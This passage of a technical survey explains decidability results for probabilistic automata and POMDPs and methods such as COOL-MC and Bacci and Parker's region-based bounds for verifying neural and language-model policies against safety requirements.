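The first row holds because one can shorten long words without lowering their acceptance probability. For example, in an automaton with 15 states and at most two accepting runs per word, each point in a word can be described by the state of each run and whether the two runs have already separated. There are 15 × 15 × 2 = 450 combinations, so a word of 450 letters or more must repeat one. Deleting the letters between the repeats keeps both runs accepting and different, and only removes factors of at most 1 from each run's probability, so the acceptance probability does not fall. Some word with fewer than 450 letters therefore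 has the highest acceptance probability. No formula gives such a length for automata in general.

This search can still require a lot of computation. According to *Decision Questions for Probabilistic Automata on Small Alphabets* (2021), emptiness is in NP if the maximum number of runs is fixed in advance, but PSPACE-hard for finitely ambiguous automata in general.

Restricting the words instead of the automaton often helps less than expected. Bell (2019) proved in *Polynomially Ambiguous Probabilistic Automata on Restricted Languages* that emptiness remains undecidable for polynomially ambiguous automata even if the order of the letters makes no difference. With a single letter, the automaton is a Markov chain, and the emptiness problem is whether the chance of being in certain states exceeds 1/2 at any step. Daviaud and colleagues note that the decidability of this problem is equivalent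 to longstanding open problems in number theory. By contrast, the chance of ever having visited those states can be computed by solving a system of linear equations.

### Cutting off runs after N random choices

Daviaud and colleagues solve the gap problem for polynomially ambiguous automata by approximation. Given an automaton A, they build a copy A′ that behaves like A but rejects any run that makes more than N random choices. A random choice is a step with more than one possible successor, and choosing the starting state also counts. If A has d states, each word has at most dᴺ accepting runs in A′, so A′ is finitely ambiguous.

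A′ never accepts a word with higher probability than A, because it only drops runs. To bound the loss, let α be the largest transition probability in A below 1. A run with m random choices has probability at most αᵐ. If at most P(m) accepting runs on a word make exactly m choices, the loss on that word is at most

α^(N+1) × P(N+1) + α^(N+2) × P(N+2) + …

Suppose that α = 1/2 and P(m) = m + 1. The sum is then

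(N+2)/2^(N+1) + (N+3)/2^(N+2) + … = (N+3)/2ᴺ

For N = 10 this is 0.0127, and for N = 11 it is 14/2048, or about 0.0068. Cutting every run after 11 random choices therefore changes the acceptance probability by less than 0.01, even for a word with a million letters.

The remaining step is to decide whether A′ accepts any word with probability above 1/2. If it does, so does A, and by the promise of the gap problem, A must accept some word with probability above 1/2 + ε. If it doesn't, A accepts every word with probability at most 1/2 + ε, so the other case of the promise must hold.

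The hard part of the proof is finding a suitable P. Since each choice can have up to d outcomes, the obvious bound grows like dᵐ, and dᵐ × αᵐ need not shrink. Daviaud and colleagues get a better bound by dividing the states into components, within which every state can reach every other. Inside a component, a word can lead from one state to another by only one run, because a second run would create the two loops that make an automaton exponentially ambiguous. This leaves room for at most d² runs inside the component at a time. Any further branches have to leave it, and they can never return. Counting the branches component by component gives

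P(m) = 2ᵈ × ((m+1) × d²)^(d³)

This is a polynomial in m, so the factor αᵐ eventually outweighs it and a suitable N always exists, though it may be very large. With 15 states and α = 1/2, the formula requires N to be about 81,000 for an error of 0.01, and A′ may then have up to 15⁸¹⁰⁰⁰ accepting runs on a word. The proof shows that the problem is decidable but does not give a usable method for automata of that size.

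### Scripts that come arbitrarily close to certain success

A defender might settle for the weaker question of whether there are scripts whose chance of success is arbitrarily close to 1. This is the value 1 problem, and it is also undecidable. *Deciding the Value 1 Problem of Probabilistic Leaktight Automata* (Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj, 2011) proves this even for automata with only one random transition. The problem is harder than emptiness in one respect. A search can confirm that some script exceeds a threshold, but no search can confirm every "yes" to the value 1 problem, because a single script never shows that others come closer to 1. *What is known about the Value 1 Problem for Probabilistic Automata?* (Fijalkow, 2014) places the problem exactly one level above the halting problem in the hierarchy of undecidable problems.

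Much of the difficulty comes from comparing rare events. Fijalkow, Gimbert and Oualhadj describe a small automaton with an adjustable probability x. If x is above 1/2, some words are accepted with probability arbitrarily close to 1. If x is 1/2 or less, no word is accepted with probability above 1/2. The best words consist of many long rounds. In each round, permanent success and permanent failure are both very unlikely, and x determines which is more likely. An error of 0.0001 in x can therefore change the best acceptance probability from 1/2 to almost 1.

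They call such a vanishing flow of probability out of an otherwise stable set of states a leak, and an automaton without leaks "leaktight". For leaktight automata the value 1 problem is PSPACE-complete, and so decidable. Their algorithm represents each letter by a diagram with an arrow from one state to another wherever the transition is possible. It then adds new diagrams in two ways:

- It joins two diagrams by following an arrow of the first and then an arrow of the second.
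- If following a diagram twice gives the same arrows as following it once, it adds a diagram for repeating it indefinitely, which keeps only the arrows to states that the automaton does not eventually leave for good.

For the breaking machine, the letter a has arrows from working to working, from working to broken and from broken to broken. Repeating a removes the arrow from working to working, because the machine eventually breaks. Every remaining arrow leads to "broken", so if that is the accepting state, the automaton has value 1. The algorithm always stops, because there are only finitely many diagrams on d states. It can ignore the sizes of the probabilities because, without leaks, how fast they vanish doesn't affect the answer.

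Hierarchical automata are a special case of polynomially ambiguous automata, so their gap problem is decidable. Each state has a level, and at each letter at most one possible successor is on the current level. All the others are on higher levels, from which the automaton cannot return to a lower level. The breaking machine is an example. Hierarchical automata are polynomially ambiguous because no word can lead from a state back to itself by two different runs.

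A "no" answer to the value 1 problem is a weak safety guarantee. It means that the attacker's chance of success stays below some limit less than 1, but that limit could be 0.999.

### Models that sometimes reveal their state

A belief summarises the past in a POMDP by assigning a probability to each state. There are infinitely many beliefs. The belief support is a cruder summary that records only which states are possible. A model with 15 states has 32,767 belief supports, and they form an ordinary finite MDP. Belly, Fijalkow and colleagues (2024) asked in *Revelations* when analysing this belief-support MDP is enough.

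The belief support is not enough in general. Suppose a system without signals is certain to move from state 1 to state 2 eventually and then stays there. After the first step the belief support is always {1, 2}, although state 1 becomes ever less likely. The support is therefore the same whether the system has an even chance of being in state 1 or has almost certainly left it.

Such losses of information cannot build up forever if the support shrinks to a single state from time to time. Belly and colleagues call a POMDP weakly revealing if, under every policy, the support shrinks to a single state infinitely often with probability 1. A system that keeps resetting and signals each reset is an example. In a strongly revealing POMDP, every possible transition has some chance of producing a signal that identifies the new state. Their example is a game with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening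 usually gives an unreliable hint, but it occasionally gives a signal that identifies the tiger's door with certainty.

| Can some policy ensure this with probability 1? | Any POMDP | Weakly revealing | Strongly revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target state | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Visit good states infinitely often | Decidable | Decidable | Decidable |
| Visit bad states only finitely often | Undecidable | Decidable | Decidable |
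| Satisfy a given parity condition | Undecidable | Undecidable | Decidable |

A parity condition assigns a number to each state and requires the highest number that occurs infinitely often to be even. It can express, for example, that every fault is eventually followed by a repair. The decidable cases take exponential time to solve.

Weak revelation does not suffice for all parity conditions because the agent may gain by waiting longer and longer between revelations. In one of Belly and colleagues' examples, the agent collects enough evidence in round n to reduce its chance of a mistake to 1/2ⁿ. The expected total number of mistakes is then finite, so with probability 1 the mistakes eventually stop, but the agent needs unlimited memory to count the rounds. Chatterjee and colleagues showed in 2013 that all the probability-1 questions in the table become decidable for every POMDP when policies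 are restricted to finite memory, which every policy that runs on a real computer has. Threshold questions remain undecidable even with this restriction.

Those questions need the stronger condition. *Revealing POMDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that an exponential-time algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a target, or of satisfying any parity condition, in strongly revealing POMDPs. The gap problem for an attacker is therefore decidable if each step has even a 1-in-1,000 chance of showing the attacker the current state.

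One can add such signals to any model. Belly and colleagues propose this as an "optimistic" way to analyse a POMDP, since extra information never hurts whoever picks the actions. If an attacker picks them, the result is a valid upper bound on harm, and never higher than the bound for an attacker who sees everything. But adding signals doesn't help with Rote's amplified automaton. An attacker can wait for a signal, however rare, that shows the inner automaton in an accepting state before ending the round, so the bound is still 1 in both the safe and the unsafe case.

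The results are also limited to one decision-maker. Belly and colleagues prove that when a defender and an attacker both choose actions, it is undecidable, even with strong revelations, whether the defender can make bad states occur only finitely often with probability 1.

### Models in which the distant past stops mattering

A hidden reset gives the attacker no information, but it can help the verifier. Suppose that after each message a chatbot's memory has a 1% chance of returning to its initial state, and the attacker can't tell when this happens. If two copies of the chatbot start in different states and receive the same 459 messages, the probabilities of their states then differ by at most 0.01, so earlier messages have little effect on the current state.

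In their 2024 paper, Chatterjee and colleagues call a blind MDP ergodic if every sufficiently long sequence of actions makes the starting state almost irrelevant in this way. They measure the influence of the starting state with the coefficient

τ(P) = ½ × the largest value, over pairs of rows i and j, of Σ_k |P(i, k) − P(j, k)|

The coefficient of the matrix P is 0 if all its rows are the same and 1 if two rows have no possible successor in common. The coefficient of a product of matrices is at most the product of their coefficients. In the example, each message has a coefficient of at most 0.99, so the coefficient for 459 messages is at most 0.99⁴⁵⁹.

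They prove that the best long-run average reward of an ergodic blind MDP can be approximated to any precision. For the chatbot, this reward could be the largest fraction of time an attacker can keep it in a bad state. The method divides time into blocks of n actions, where n is large enough to make the coefficient at most ε. At the end of each block, it replaces the exact belief with one that doesn't depend on the belief at the start of the block. This leaves finitely many beliefs and changes the average reward by at most 4ε. However, it is undecidable whether the best average exceeds a given threshold.

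Checking whether a blind MDP with d states is ergodic may require examining all action sequences of length up to (3ᵈ − 2^(d+1) + 1)/2, which is about 7.1 million for 15 states. However, if all transitions have positive probability, the model is ergodic.

Rote's seven-state automaton has this property, so only the last letters of a word noticeably affect its acceptance probability. Trying short words is therefore enough to approximate the highest acceptance probability, although the exact threshold question is undecidable. This argument does not apply to the amplified version, because it accepts or rejects permanently. A model with two different permanent outcomes, such as the delivery robot's finished and unsafe states, is never ergodic. Ergodicity can therefore help bound how often a recoverable fault occurs, but not the chance of an irreversible accident.

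### Where learned policies fall

Most stochastic neural policies are exponentially ambiguous in an environment where situations recur. If a robot chooses at random between two corridors of equal length that lead to the same junction, and then returns to its starting point, n rounds have 2ⁿ possible runs. Making some runs unlikely doesn't reduce the ambiguity, which depends only on which runs are possible. A deterministic policy is a better candidate for these restricted classes. For example, if the only randomness comes from parts that fail permanently, the policy and its environment together can form a hierarchical automaton.

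Logging the random choices can also change which class a model belongs to. The 2026 paper by Fijalkow and colleagues introduces posterior-deterministic POMDPs, in which the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. The next state may still be random given the current state and action, as long as the observation reveals it. The number of states the system could be in therefore never grows, and an observer who knows the state once can track it from then on. An algorithm can approximate the maximum probability of reaching a target in these models to any precision. It explores possible histories as a tree and narrows an upper and a lower bound until they are within the required precision of each other. It takes triply exponential time, and whether a faster algorithm exists is open.

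A language model can belong to this class, because its next-token probabilities depend only on its fixed weights and the preceding text. If a user sees every sampled token but doesn't know which of ten system prompts (the operator's hidden instructions) is in use, the only hidden part of the state is the prompt, which never changes. A model that keeps private notes between turns falls outside the class, because the notes are random and affect later answers.

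If only an auditor sees the log, the attacker's problem stays the same. The auditor can still calculate what an attacker with access to the log could achieve, which is an upper bound on what an attacker without access could achieve.

Fijalkow and colleagues point out that one can approximate the best chance of avoiding a set of states forever in every POMDP. A designer can therefore estimate how safe the best controller with given sensors would be. No such method exists for the best chance of reaching those states, which a defender wants to know about an attacker.

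### Automata learned from language models

Another approach is to extract a small automaton from the network, usually a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA), and check that instead. Each state of a PDFA assigns a probability to every possible next symbol, including a stop symbol, and the symbol chosen determines the next state. All the randomness is visible in the text, so a PDFA that generates text alone is a finite Markov chain, and one that alternates with a user is an ordinary MDP.

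*Congruence-Based Learning of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite Automata* (Carrasco, Mayr and Yovine, 2024) adapts L*, Dana Angluin's classic algorithm. The learner queries the model for its next-symbol probabilities after selected strings. It then assigns two strings to the same state if the model behaves equivalently after both, whatever continuation is added to each of them, provided it is the same one. One definition of equivalence divides the range from 0 to 1 into κ equal intervals and requires each symbol's two probabilities to lie in the same interval.

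The algorithm is certain to finish only if the number of states is finite. Carrasco and colleagues describe a model with one letter that continues with probability 0.4 at some positions and 0.6 at the others. If the positions with 0.4 are spaced further and further apart, no finite automaton can reproduce the pattern. However, an automaton with a single state and a probability of 0.5 is never off by more than 0.1. Merging states that are merely similar would allow this smaller automaton, but the result can depend on arbitrary choices because similarity is not transitive. With a tolerance of 0.15, for example, 0.5 is similar to both 0.4 and 0.6, but 0.4 and 0.6 are not similar to each other.

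A language model with a fixed context window has finitely many states, but possibly far too many. OpenAI's GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and a window of 1,024, which allows roughly 10⁴⁸⁰⁰ contexts. *Analyzing constrained LLM through PDFA-learning* (2024) applies the method to GPT-2 after restricting its output with an automaton or a sampling rule, such as one that allows only the k most likely symbols. Any guarantee then covers the restricted generator.

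Even a correctly learned automaton only approximates the network. With κ intervals, each symbol's probability may be off by up to 1/κ. For ten symbols plus the stop symbol and κ = 10,000, the probability of any event can shift by at most 11 × 0.0001 / 2 = 0.00055 per step, or 0.011 over 20 steps. If the automaton produces a forbidden output within 20 symbols with probability 0.001, the network does so with probability at most 0.012. With 50,000 tokens, the same calculation gives a useless bound after a single step. Without a limit on length, the errors can add up indefinitely.

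This calculation assumes that the automaton is right about every string. L* relies on a teacher who can confirm this or supply a counterexample. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) notes that simulating such a teacher is often impossible in practice. Testing finitely many strings is not a substitute, because infinitely many automata agree with any finite set of examples, as *L\*LM* (2024) points out. Random testing can provide a "probably approximately correct" guarantee that, with high confidence, the automaton and the network disagree on only a small fraction of strings drawn from the test distribution. However, an attacker can choose strings that the test distribution almost never produces, and the guarantee allows the automaton to be wrong about all of them. Markov models estimated from an agent's logs have a similar weakness.

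## Neural control policies checked by probabilistic model checking

An automaton extracted from a network may behave differently from the network. Checking the network itself, combined with an explicit model of its environment, avoids this problem but requires someone to write that model. If the environment has finitely many states, this approach gives the probability that the policy fails, up to a small numerical error. For continuous environments, where the state might be a car's speed and position, it gives an upper bound on that probability over a small number of steps.

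### Building the chain one state at a time

COOL-MC is a tool that connects trained policies to Storm, a program for probabilistic model checking. Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2022), in *COOL-MC*, designed it for environments that a user describes as an MDP. Each state is a list of numbers, such as a taxi's coordinates and its remaining fuel. The tool builds the Markov chain as follows:

1. Put the initial state on a list.
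2. Take a state off the list, feed it to the network and read the network's output.
3. Look up in the MDP where the chosen action can lead, and with what probabilities.
4. Add every new successor to the list, and repeat until the list is empty.

The 2022 version of the method follows only the network's most likely action in each state. Gross and Spieker extended it to stochastic policies by following every action that has a nonzero probability and weighting the results by those probabilities, as with the coin-tossing robot.

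### From the chain to a probability

Suppose the delivery robot now works in a corridor that is sometimes crowded, and its network is more careful in a crowd. Combining the network's probabilities with the environment might give this chain:

| From | To clear | To crowded | To unsafe | To finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Crowded | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Let c(k) and b(k) be the chances of becoming unsafe within k steps from a clear and a crowded corridor. Both are 0 for k = 0. Taking one step and averaging over where the robot lands gives

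c(k + 1) = 0.8 × c(k) + 0.1 × b(k)

b(k + 1) = 0.5 × c(k) + 0.4 × b(k) + 0.05

Each round of this calculation multiplies the chain's matrix by the latest list of values. For an unlimited horizon, the values no longer depend on the number of steps, so they satisfy c = 0.8c + 0.1b and b = 0.5c + 0.4b + 0.05, which gives c = 1/14 and b = 1/7.

| Steps | Risk from clear | Risk from crowded |
|---|---|---|
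| 1 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.005 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.011 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.042 | 0.114 |
| Unlimited | 0.071 | 0.143 |

The equation for the finished state, where the robot stays forever, is x = x, which every number solves. Before solving the equations, a model checker therefore finds the states in the chain that cannot reach an unsafe state and sets their risk to 0.

The method for until formulas is much the same. To find the chance that the robot finishes without meeting a crowd, one gives the crowded state the value 0. The equation for the clear corridor becomes x = 0.8x + 0.1, so the chance is 0.5.

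PCTL also allows formulas inside formulas, such as

P≥0.9 [ G≤10 P≤0.05 [ F≤3 unsafe ] ]

This formula requires that, with probability at least 0.9, the robot spends the next 10 steps in states where the risk over three further steps is at most 0.05. The checker starts with the inner formula, which is true in the clear corridor, where the risk is 0.011, and false in the crowded one, where it is 0.081. It labels the states with these results and then treats the label like any other. The robot avoids crowds for 10 steps with probability 0.55, which is below 0.9, so the whole formula is false.

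For a chain with m transitions, calculating a probability over at most k steps takes about k × m multiplications. Solving the equations for n states by elimination takes about n³ operations, or 10¹⁸ for a million states. Model checkers therefore usually repeat the step-by-step calculation until the values barely change. This can take a long time, and small changes between rounds do not prove that the values are close to the exact ones. After 10 steps, the value for the clear corridor is still 40% too low. To guard against this error, some methods compute an upper bound as well as a lower one and stop when the two are close.

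Checking a complete formula takes time polynomial in the number of states and proportional to the formula's length and its largest step limit. The problem is therefore tractable in theory, but the number of states can be enormous.

### State explosion

Gross, Jansen and colleagues ran their benchmarks on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. All the policies in this table are networks with four layers of 512 neurons:

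| Environment | States in the full MDP | States in the chain | Transitions in the chain | Time to build | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 507 | 5 s | under 1 s |
| James Bond (simplified Atari game) | 172,032 | 159,744 | 1.1 million | 1,997 s | under 1 s |
| Collision avoidance, 10 × 10 | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 29 million | 3,106 s | 226 s |
| Collision avoidance, 11 × 11 | 1,885,813 | 1,771,561 | 52 million | 3,909 s | 314 s |
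| Collision avoidance, 12 × 12 | 3,148,444 | 2,985,984 | 89 million | 6,619 s | Failed |

In the collision benchmark, an agent and two obstacles move around a square grid. On a 10 × 10 grid, each can be in 100 places, so there are 100³, or one million, combinations. A third obstacle would raise this to 100 million. This growth, called state explosion, explains why the tool could handle an 11 × 11 grid but not a 12 × 12 one.

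Keeping only the actions the policy chooses turns the MDP into a Markov chain, which can be smaller to check. The taxi's policy reaches only 252 of 8,576 states. On the 10 × 10 grid, almost all states remain reachable, but the chain has a quarter of the MDP's 119 million transitions. Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but could still check the chain.

The size of the network matters much less, because the tool runs the network once for each state and doesn't analyze its internals. A network that takes twice as long to run therefore at most doubles the building time. In Gross and Spieker's later tests, a policy with 64 neurons per layer took about 85 milliseconds per state, while one with 1,024 neurons per layer took 32. The smaller network's environment had many more transitions per state, which apparently outweighed the difference in size. Running time does become a problem for very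 large models, since a language model that needs one second per state would take about 12 days to cover a million states.

### The most likely action and the sampled action

Gross and Spieker compared the chain for a stochastic policy with the one that COOL-MC builds from the most likely actions only:

| Question | Most likely action only | Full stochastic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway: does a chicken ever get across the road? | 0.7 (123 states, 2.5 s) | 0.7 (496 states, 11 s) |
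| Avoidance: is there a collision in under 100 steps? | 0.84 (625 states, 1.5 s) | 0.84 (15,625 states, 1,325 s) |
| Crazy Climber: does the climber ever collide with an object? | 0.0 (8,192 states, 146 s) | 1.0 (40,960 states, 1,313 s) |

In Crazy Climber, the shortcut reports perfect safety for a policy that is certain to collide eventually. An unlimited horizon can make the difference this extreme. If a policy makes a fatal move with probability one in a million at each step, its risk is about 0.0001 over 100 steps but 1 over unlimited time. The result of 1.0 therefore doesn't show whether the climber typically collides after ten steps or after ten million, whereas a formula with a step limit would.

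The full check also takes much more computation. In all of these tests, the stochastic policy could reach every state that the environment model contained for the property in question. Networks tend to give every action some probability, so exploring only the states the policy can reach saves little. A policy that always takes the most likely action instead of sampling is easier to check, but the result applies only if the deployed system also chooses actions that way.

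### Bridges, sepsis and language models

Recent work applies COOL-MC to more realistic problems. In *COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) trained a policy to maintain three bridges over 20 years on a limited budget. The full MDP has 156,579 states and 51 million transitions, but the Markov chain induced by the policy for the main safety question has only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Within 51 seconds, the tool computed a 3.55% probability that at least one bridge fails under this policy. The best possible policy has a failure probability of 0, so the trained policy's risk is avoidable. The deterioration rates are artificial, so the 3.55% figure doesn't apply to real bridges.

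The same policy exhausts its budget with probability 0.00000117. On average, this would happen once in about 850,000 simulated runs, whereas model checking computes the probability directly from the chain. Covering such rare events is one of the main advantages of enumerating states over sampling runs.

A second case study concerns sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) uses a model with 717 states, estimated from the records of about 17,000 patients. In this model, the chance of survival is 0.633 under the worst possible treatment policy and 0.8751 under the best, which the trained policy matches.

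In further tests, however, the most important input to the network's decision in 93.4% of the states was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that the policy learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. Such a rule can be optimal in the model but fail on patients who differ from those in the records, which date from 2001 to 2012.

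Because the method treats the network as a black box, the policy can also be a language model. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) verifies such policies by describing each state in words and asking open models for the next move. In one task, an agent crosses a 4 × 4 sheet of ice with four holes and slips sideways two times out of three. The prompt contains the rules, the agent's position and an instruction to answer with a single word, such as LEFT. A few answers are enough to build the Markov chain because there are only 16 positions. The models generally did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning policies.

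The study fixed the random seed so that the model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. The result therefore covers only one deterministic policy, with a particular prompt wording and a particular program for extracting the move from the answer. A model deployed with ordinary sampling is a stochastic policy, and checking it requires the probability of each move. For a one-word answer, one can read these probabilities from the next-token probabilities, which the study's software didn't provide. If the model writes out its reasoning first, the probability of a move is a sum over all the reasoning it might write, and in practice one can only estimate it.

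Language models can also produce the policies. In Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, two of them wrote the weights of small networks directly, without any training. This is possible because a few neurons can express an exact rule. For whole numbers f and c, the expression

max(0, f − c + 1) − max(0, f − c)

is 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise, so two neurons can test whether a taxi has at least three units of fuel. COOL-MC checked each finished network and sent the result back to the language model if the policy violated the requirement. In all 18 runs of the main experiment, the first version already achieved the best possible probability.

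A separate experiment required the taxi to keep a reserve of fuel until it finished its job. In one run, the language model edited the network's weights to match a set of optimal actions more closely. The network then matched 98.4% of them but violated the safety requirement, because a few wrong actions in important states can cause a violation even when thousands of others are right. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the violation was fixed.

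### From single states to regions

Many control problems have infinitely many states. Rounding positions and speeds to a grid makes the number of states finite, but the verification result then applies only to the rounded system, which may behave differently from the original.

A feature of COOL-MC suggests a sounder approach. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge can't distinguish between 8, 9 and 10 units. At each of these levels, the tool can allow the taxi any action that its policy would take at any of the three. The result is an MDP instead of a Markov chain, and its lowest and highest failure probabilities are valid bounds whichever of the three levels the gauge shows.

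Bacci and Parker (2022), in *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, similarly group continuous states into regions. They assume that the environment is deterministic, so all the randomness comes from the policy. If two actions are available at each step, the policy can reach at most 2²⁰ (about a million) final states in 20 steps from a single starting state, and a computer could list them all. However, a useful guarantee has to hold for each of the infinitely many starting states in some range.

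The method turns the regions into the states of an interval MDP, in which each transition has a range of possible probabilities, such as 0.3 to 0.6, instead of a single number. At each step, one player chooses an action, and another chooses probabilities that lie within the ranges and add up to 1. To give an upper bound on risk, both players try to maximize the probability of failure.

In one of Bacci and Parker's benchmarks, a car follows another car and can only brake or accelerate. The following numbers are invented, but the stages are theirs. In the region R, the gap between the cars is 9 to 10 metres and the rear car is closing it at 2 to 3 metres per second. Each step lasts one second, and each action changes the speed by 1 metre per second at the start of the step.

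The first step is to find the states that the car can reach. After braking, the closing speed is 1 to 2 and the gap is 7 to 9. After accelerating, the closing speed is 3 to 4 and the gap is 5 to 7. These ranges form two new rectangles, which contain every reachable state but also some impossible ones. For example, a gap of 5 metres at a closing speed of 3 is impossible because it would require an initial gap of 8. Octagons can cut off such corners because they have diagonal edges.

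### Bounding what the network does in a region

The next task is to bound the probability of each action over the whole region. The network computes a score for every action, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Bacci and Parker find the lowest and highest possible scores with mixed-integer linear programming, which optimises a quantity subject to linear constraints when some variables must be whole numbers.

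Each neuron outputs max(0, u), where u is a weighted sum of its inputs. The program represents this with an output y, a switch d that must be 0 or 1, and a large constant M:

0 ≤ y − u ≤ M × d

0 ≤ y ≤ M × (1 − d)

The constraints force y to equal u when d is 0 and to equal 0 when d is 1. A network with two layers of 64 neurons needs 128 switches, which have 2¹²⁸ possible settings. Solvers can usually rule out most of these early, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of switches. Network size therefore matters a lot here, unlike in COOL-MC.

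Suppose the score for braking in region R lies between 0 and 2, and the score for accelerating between −1 and 1. Braking is least likely when its own score is lowest and the other is highest. Its probability is then

e⁰ / (e⁰ + e¹) ≈ 0.27

and in the opposite case it is e² / (e² + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.95. The true range may be narrower, because the extreme scores need not occur at the same point of the region.

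Abstract interpretation is a faster alternative to exact optimisation. It passes ranges of values through the network layer by layer. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, doesn't track how values are related, so if x is between 0 and 1, it puts x − x between −1 and 1 although the result is always 0. More refined versions track some linear relationships. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) found that, in benchmarks of one-step checks, tools of this kind consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew. Replacing the exact optimisation with such a tool is an obvious way to handle larger networks, but it gives looser bounds.

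### Splitting regions by entropy

A range of 0.27 to 0.95 for an action's probability is too wide to be useful, so Bacci and Parker split a region of states until the range for every action is narrower than a chosen threshold, such as 0.33. They look for a cut that separates states where an action is likely from states where it is unlikely.

To find one, they sample 1,000 points in the region and ask the network for its probabilities. They then sort the points along each direction in which a cut is possible. For each position of the cut, they label the points on one side 1 and those on the other side 0, and compute the cross-entropy

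H = −(1/m) × Σ [ Yᵢ × ln(pᵢ) + (1 − Yᵢ) × ln(1 − pᵢ) ]

where m is the number of points, Yᵢ is the label of point i and pᵢ is the probability of the action there. A low value means that the labels match the network's behaviour well.

For example, suppose four points have closing speeds of 2.9, 2.6, 2.4 and 2.1, and the network brakes at them with probability 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.35 respectively. Cutting after the first point gives H = 0.56, after the second 0.35 and after the third 0.45. The best cut is the one with the lowest H, which is after the second point, at a closing speed of about 2.5.

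Sampling can't make the final bound invalid. It only decides where to cut, and the optimiser then computes ranges that hold for every point in the new regions. Suppose it finds these:

| Part of R | Probability of braking | Probability of accelerating | Later risk after braking | Later risk after accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing speed 2 to 2.5 | 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.70 | 0 | 0.1 |
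| Closing speed 2.5 to 3 | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.35 | 0 | 0.3 |

The last two columns are upper bounds on the risk over the remaining steps, which the method has already calculated for the successor regions. In the interval MDP, the "actions" available in R are the two parts of the region, because the real state could be in either. The worst case is 0.70 × 0.1 = 0.07 for the slower part and 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.105 for the faster part. The bound for R is the larger value, 0.105.

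Without the split, the probability of accelerating could be as high as 0.73, and the later risk would be at least 0.3, so the bound would be at least 0.22. Repeating the calculation backwards from the last step gives a bound for the starting regions. Bacci and Parker prove that the true risk from any state in a region never exceeds the bound for that region.

### Short horizons and loose bounds

The experiments applied the method to three small control problems, using networks with two hidden layers of 32 or 64 neurons and a time limit of three hours. "Merging" in the table means that the program reuses an earlier region if that region contains a new one, which makes the model smaller but can loosen the bound.

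| Benchmark | Steps | Regions | Threshold for splitting | Merging | Bound on failure | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Rectangles | 0.1 | Yes | 0.63 | 30 |
| Bouncing ball | 20 | Octagons | 0.1 | Yes | 0 | 33 |
| Car following | 7 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Car following | 7 | Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Car following | 7 | Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |
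| Inverted pendulum | 6 | Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.057 | 71 |

The horizons are typically the longest that the method could handle in three hours. The rows for the ball use the larger of two starting regions. For the car, the bound fell from 0.62 to 0.031 although the policy stayed the same, so a high bound may reflect crude regions rather than a dangerous policy. If the safety limit were 0.01, even the best result for the car would not settle whether the policy is safe, because the method gives no lower bound that could prove it unsafe.

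Long horizons are difficult because errors accumulate. Once the car may be in a rectangle, the next step of the analysis has to allow for every point in it, including points no real car could have reached. The successors of these impossible points enlarge the next rectangle, and after enough steps a rectangle overlaps the crash states. Using smaller regions slows this growth but requires more of them. Dividing each variable into 10 parts gives 100 regions for two variables and 10 billion for ten.

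Interval MDPs also lose information about how transition probabilities are related. Gracia and Lahijanian (2025), in *Beyond Interval MDPs*, describe a system with random disturbances, one fifth of which always push it into one of two neighbouring regions. Which of the two it enters depends on its exact starting point. Neither region alone has a guaranteed minimum probability of being entered, so both probability intervals start at 0, and the interval MDP allows a zero probability of entering either region.

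They avoid this by assigning the probability of one fifth to the pair and letting the opponent choose between its members. They prove that such set-valued MDPs give tighter guarantees than interval MDPs for the same division into regions, and these models are also quicker to solve. They design controllers for systems with known disturbances, so applying their work to a stochastic neural policy would still require bounding the network's probabilities in each region.

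Other extensions relax the requirement of a known environment or a fixed horizon. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) builds interval MDPs from noisy observations and a limit on how sharply the system can respond to small changes, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) combines interval MDPs with parity automata, which can describe infinitely long runs. Probability ranges estimated from data may have a lower bound of 0, which leaves open whether a transition is possible, and over unlimited time this can determine the verification result. Supermartingale certificates also cover unlimited time, without unfolding the system step by step.

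### Comparing the two guarantees

| | COOL-MC | Bacci and Parker |
|---|---|---|
| States | Finite, up to 1.8 million in the 2022 tests | Continuous, with two to four variables |
| Use of the network | One query per state | Optimisation over its weights for each region |
| Networks tested | Up to four layers of 512 neurons, or 1,024 neurons in two layers, and language models | Two layers of 32 or 64 neurons |
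| Horizon | Any number of steps, or unlimited | 6 to 20 steps |
| Result | The probability of failure | An upper bound on it |
| Starting point | One state or a known distribution | Every state in a region |

COOL-MC can show conclusively whether a policy meets or breaks its safety limit. Bacci and Parker's bound covers a range of starting conditions and does not require rounding the physical system. Both methods need a correct model of the environment and a policy that depends only on the current state.

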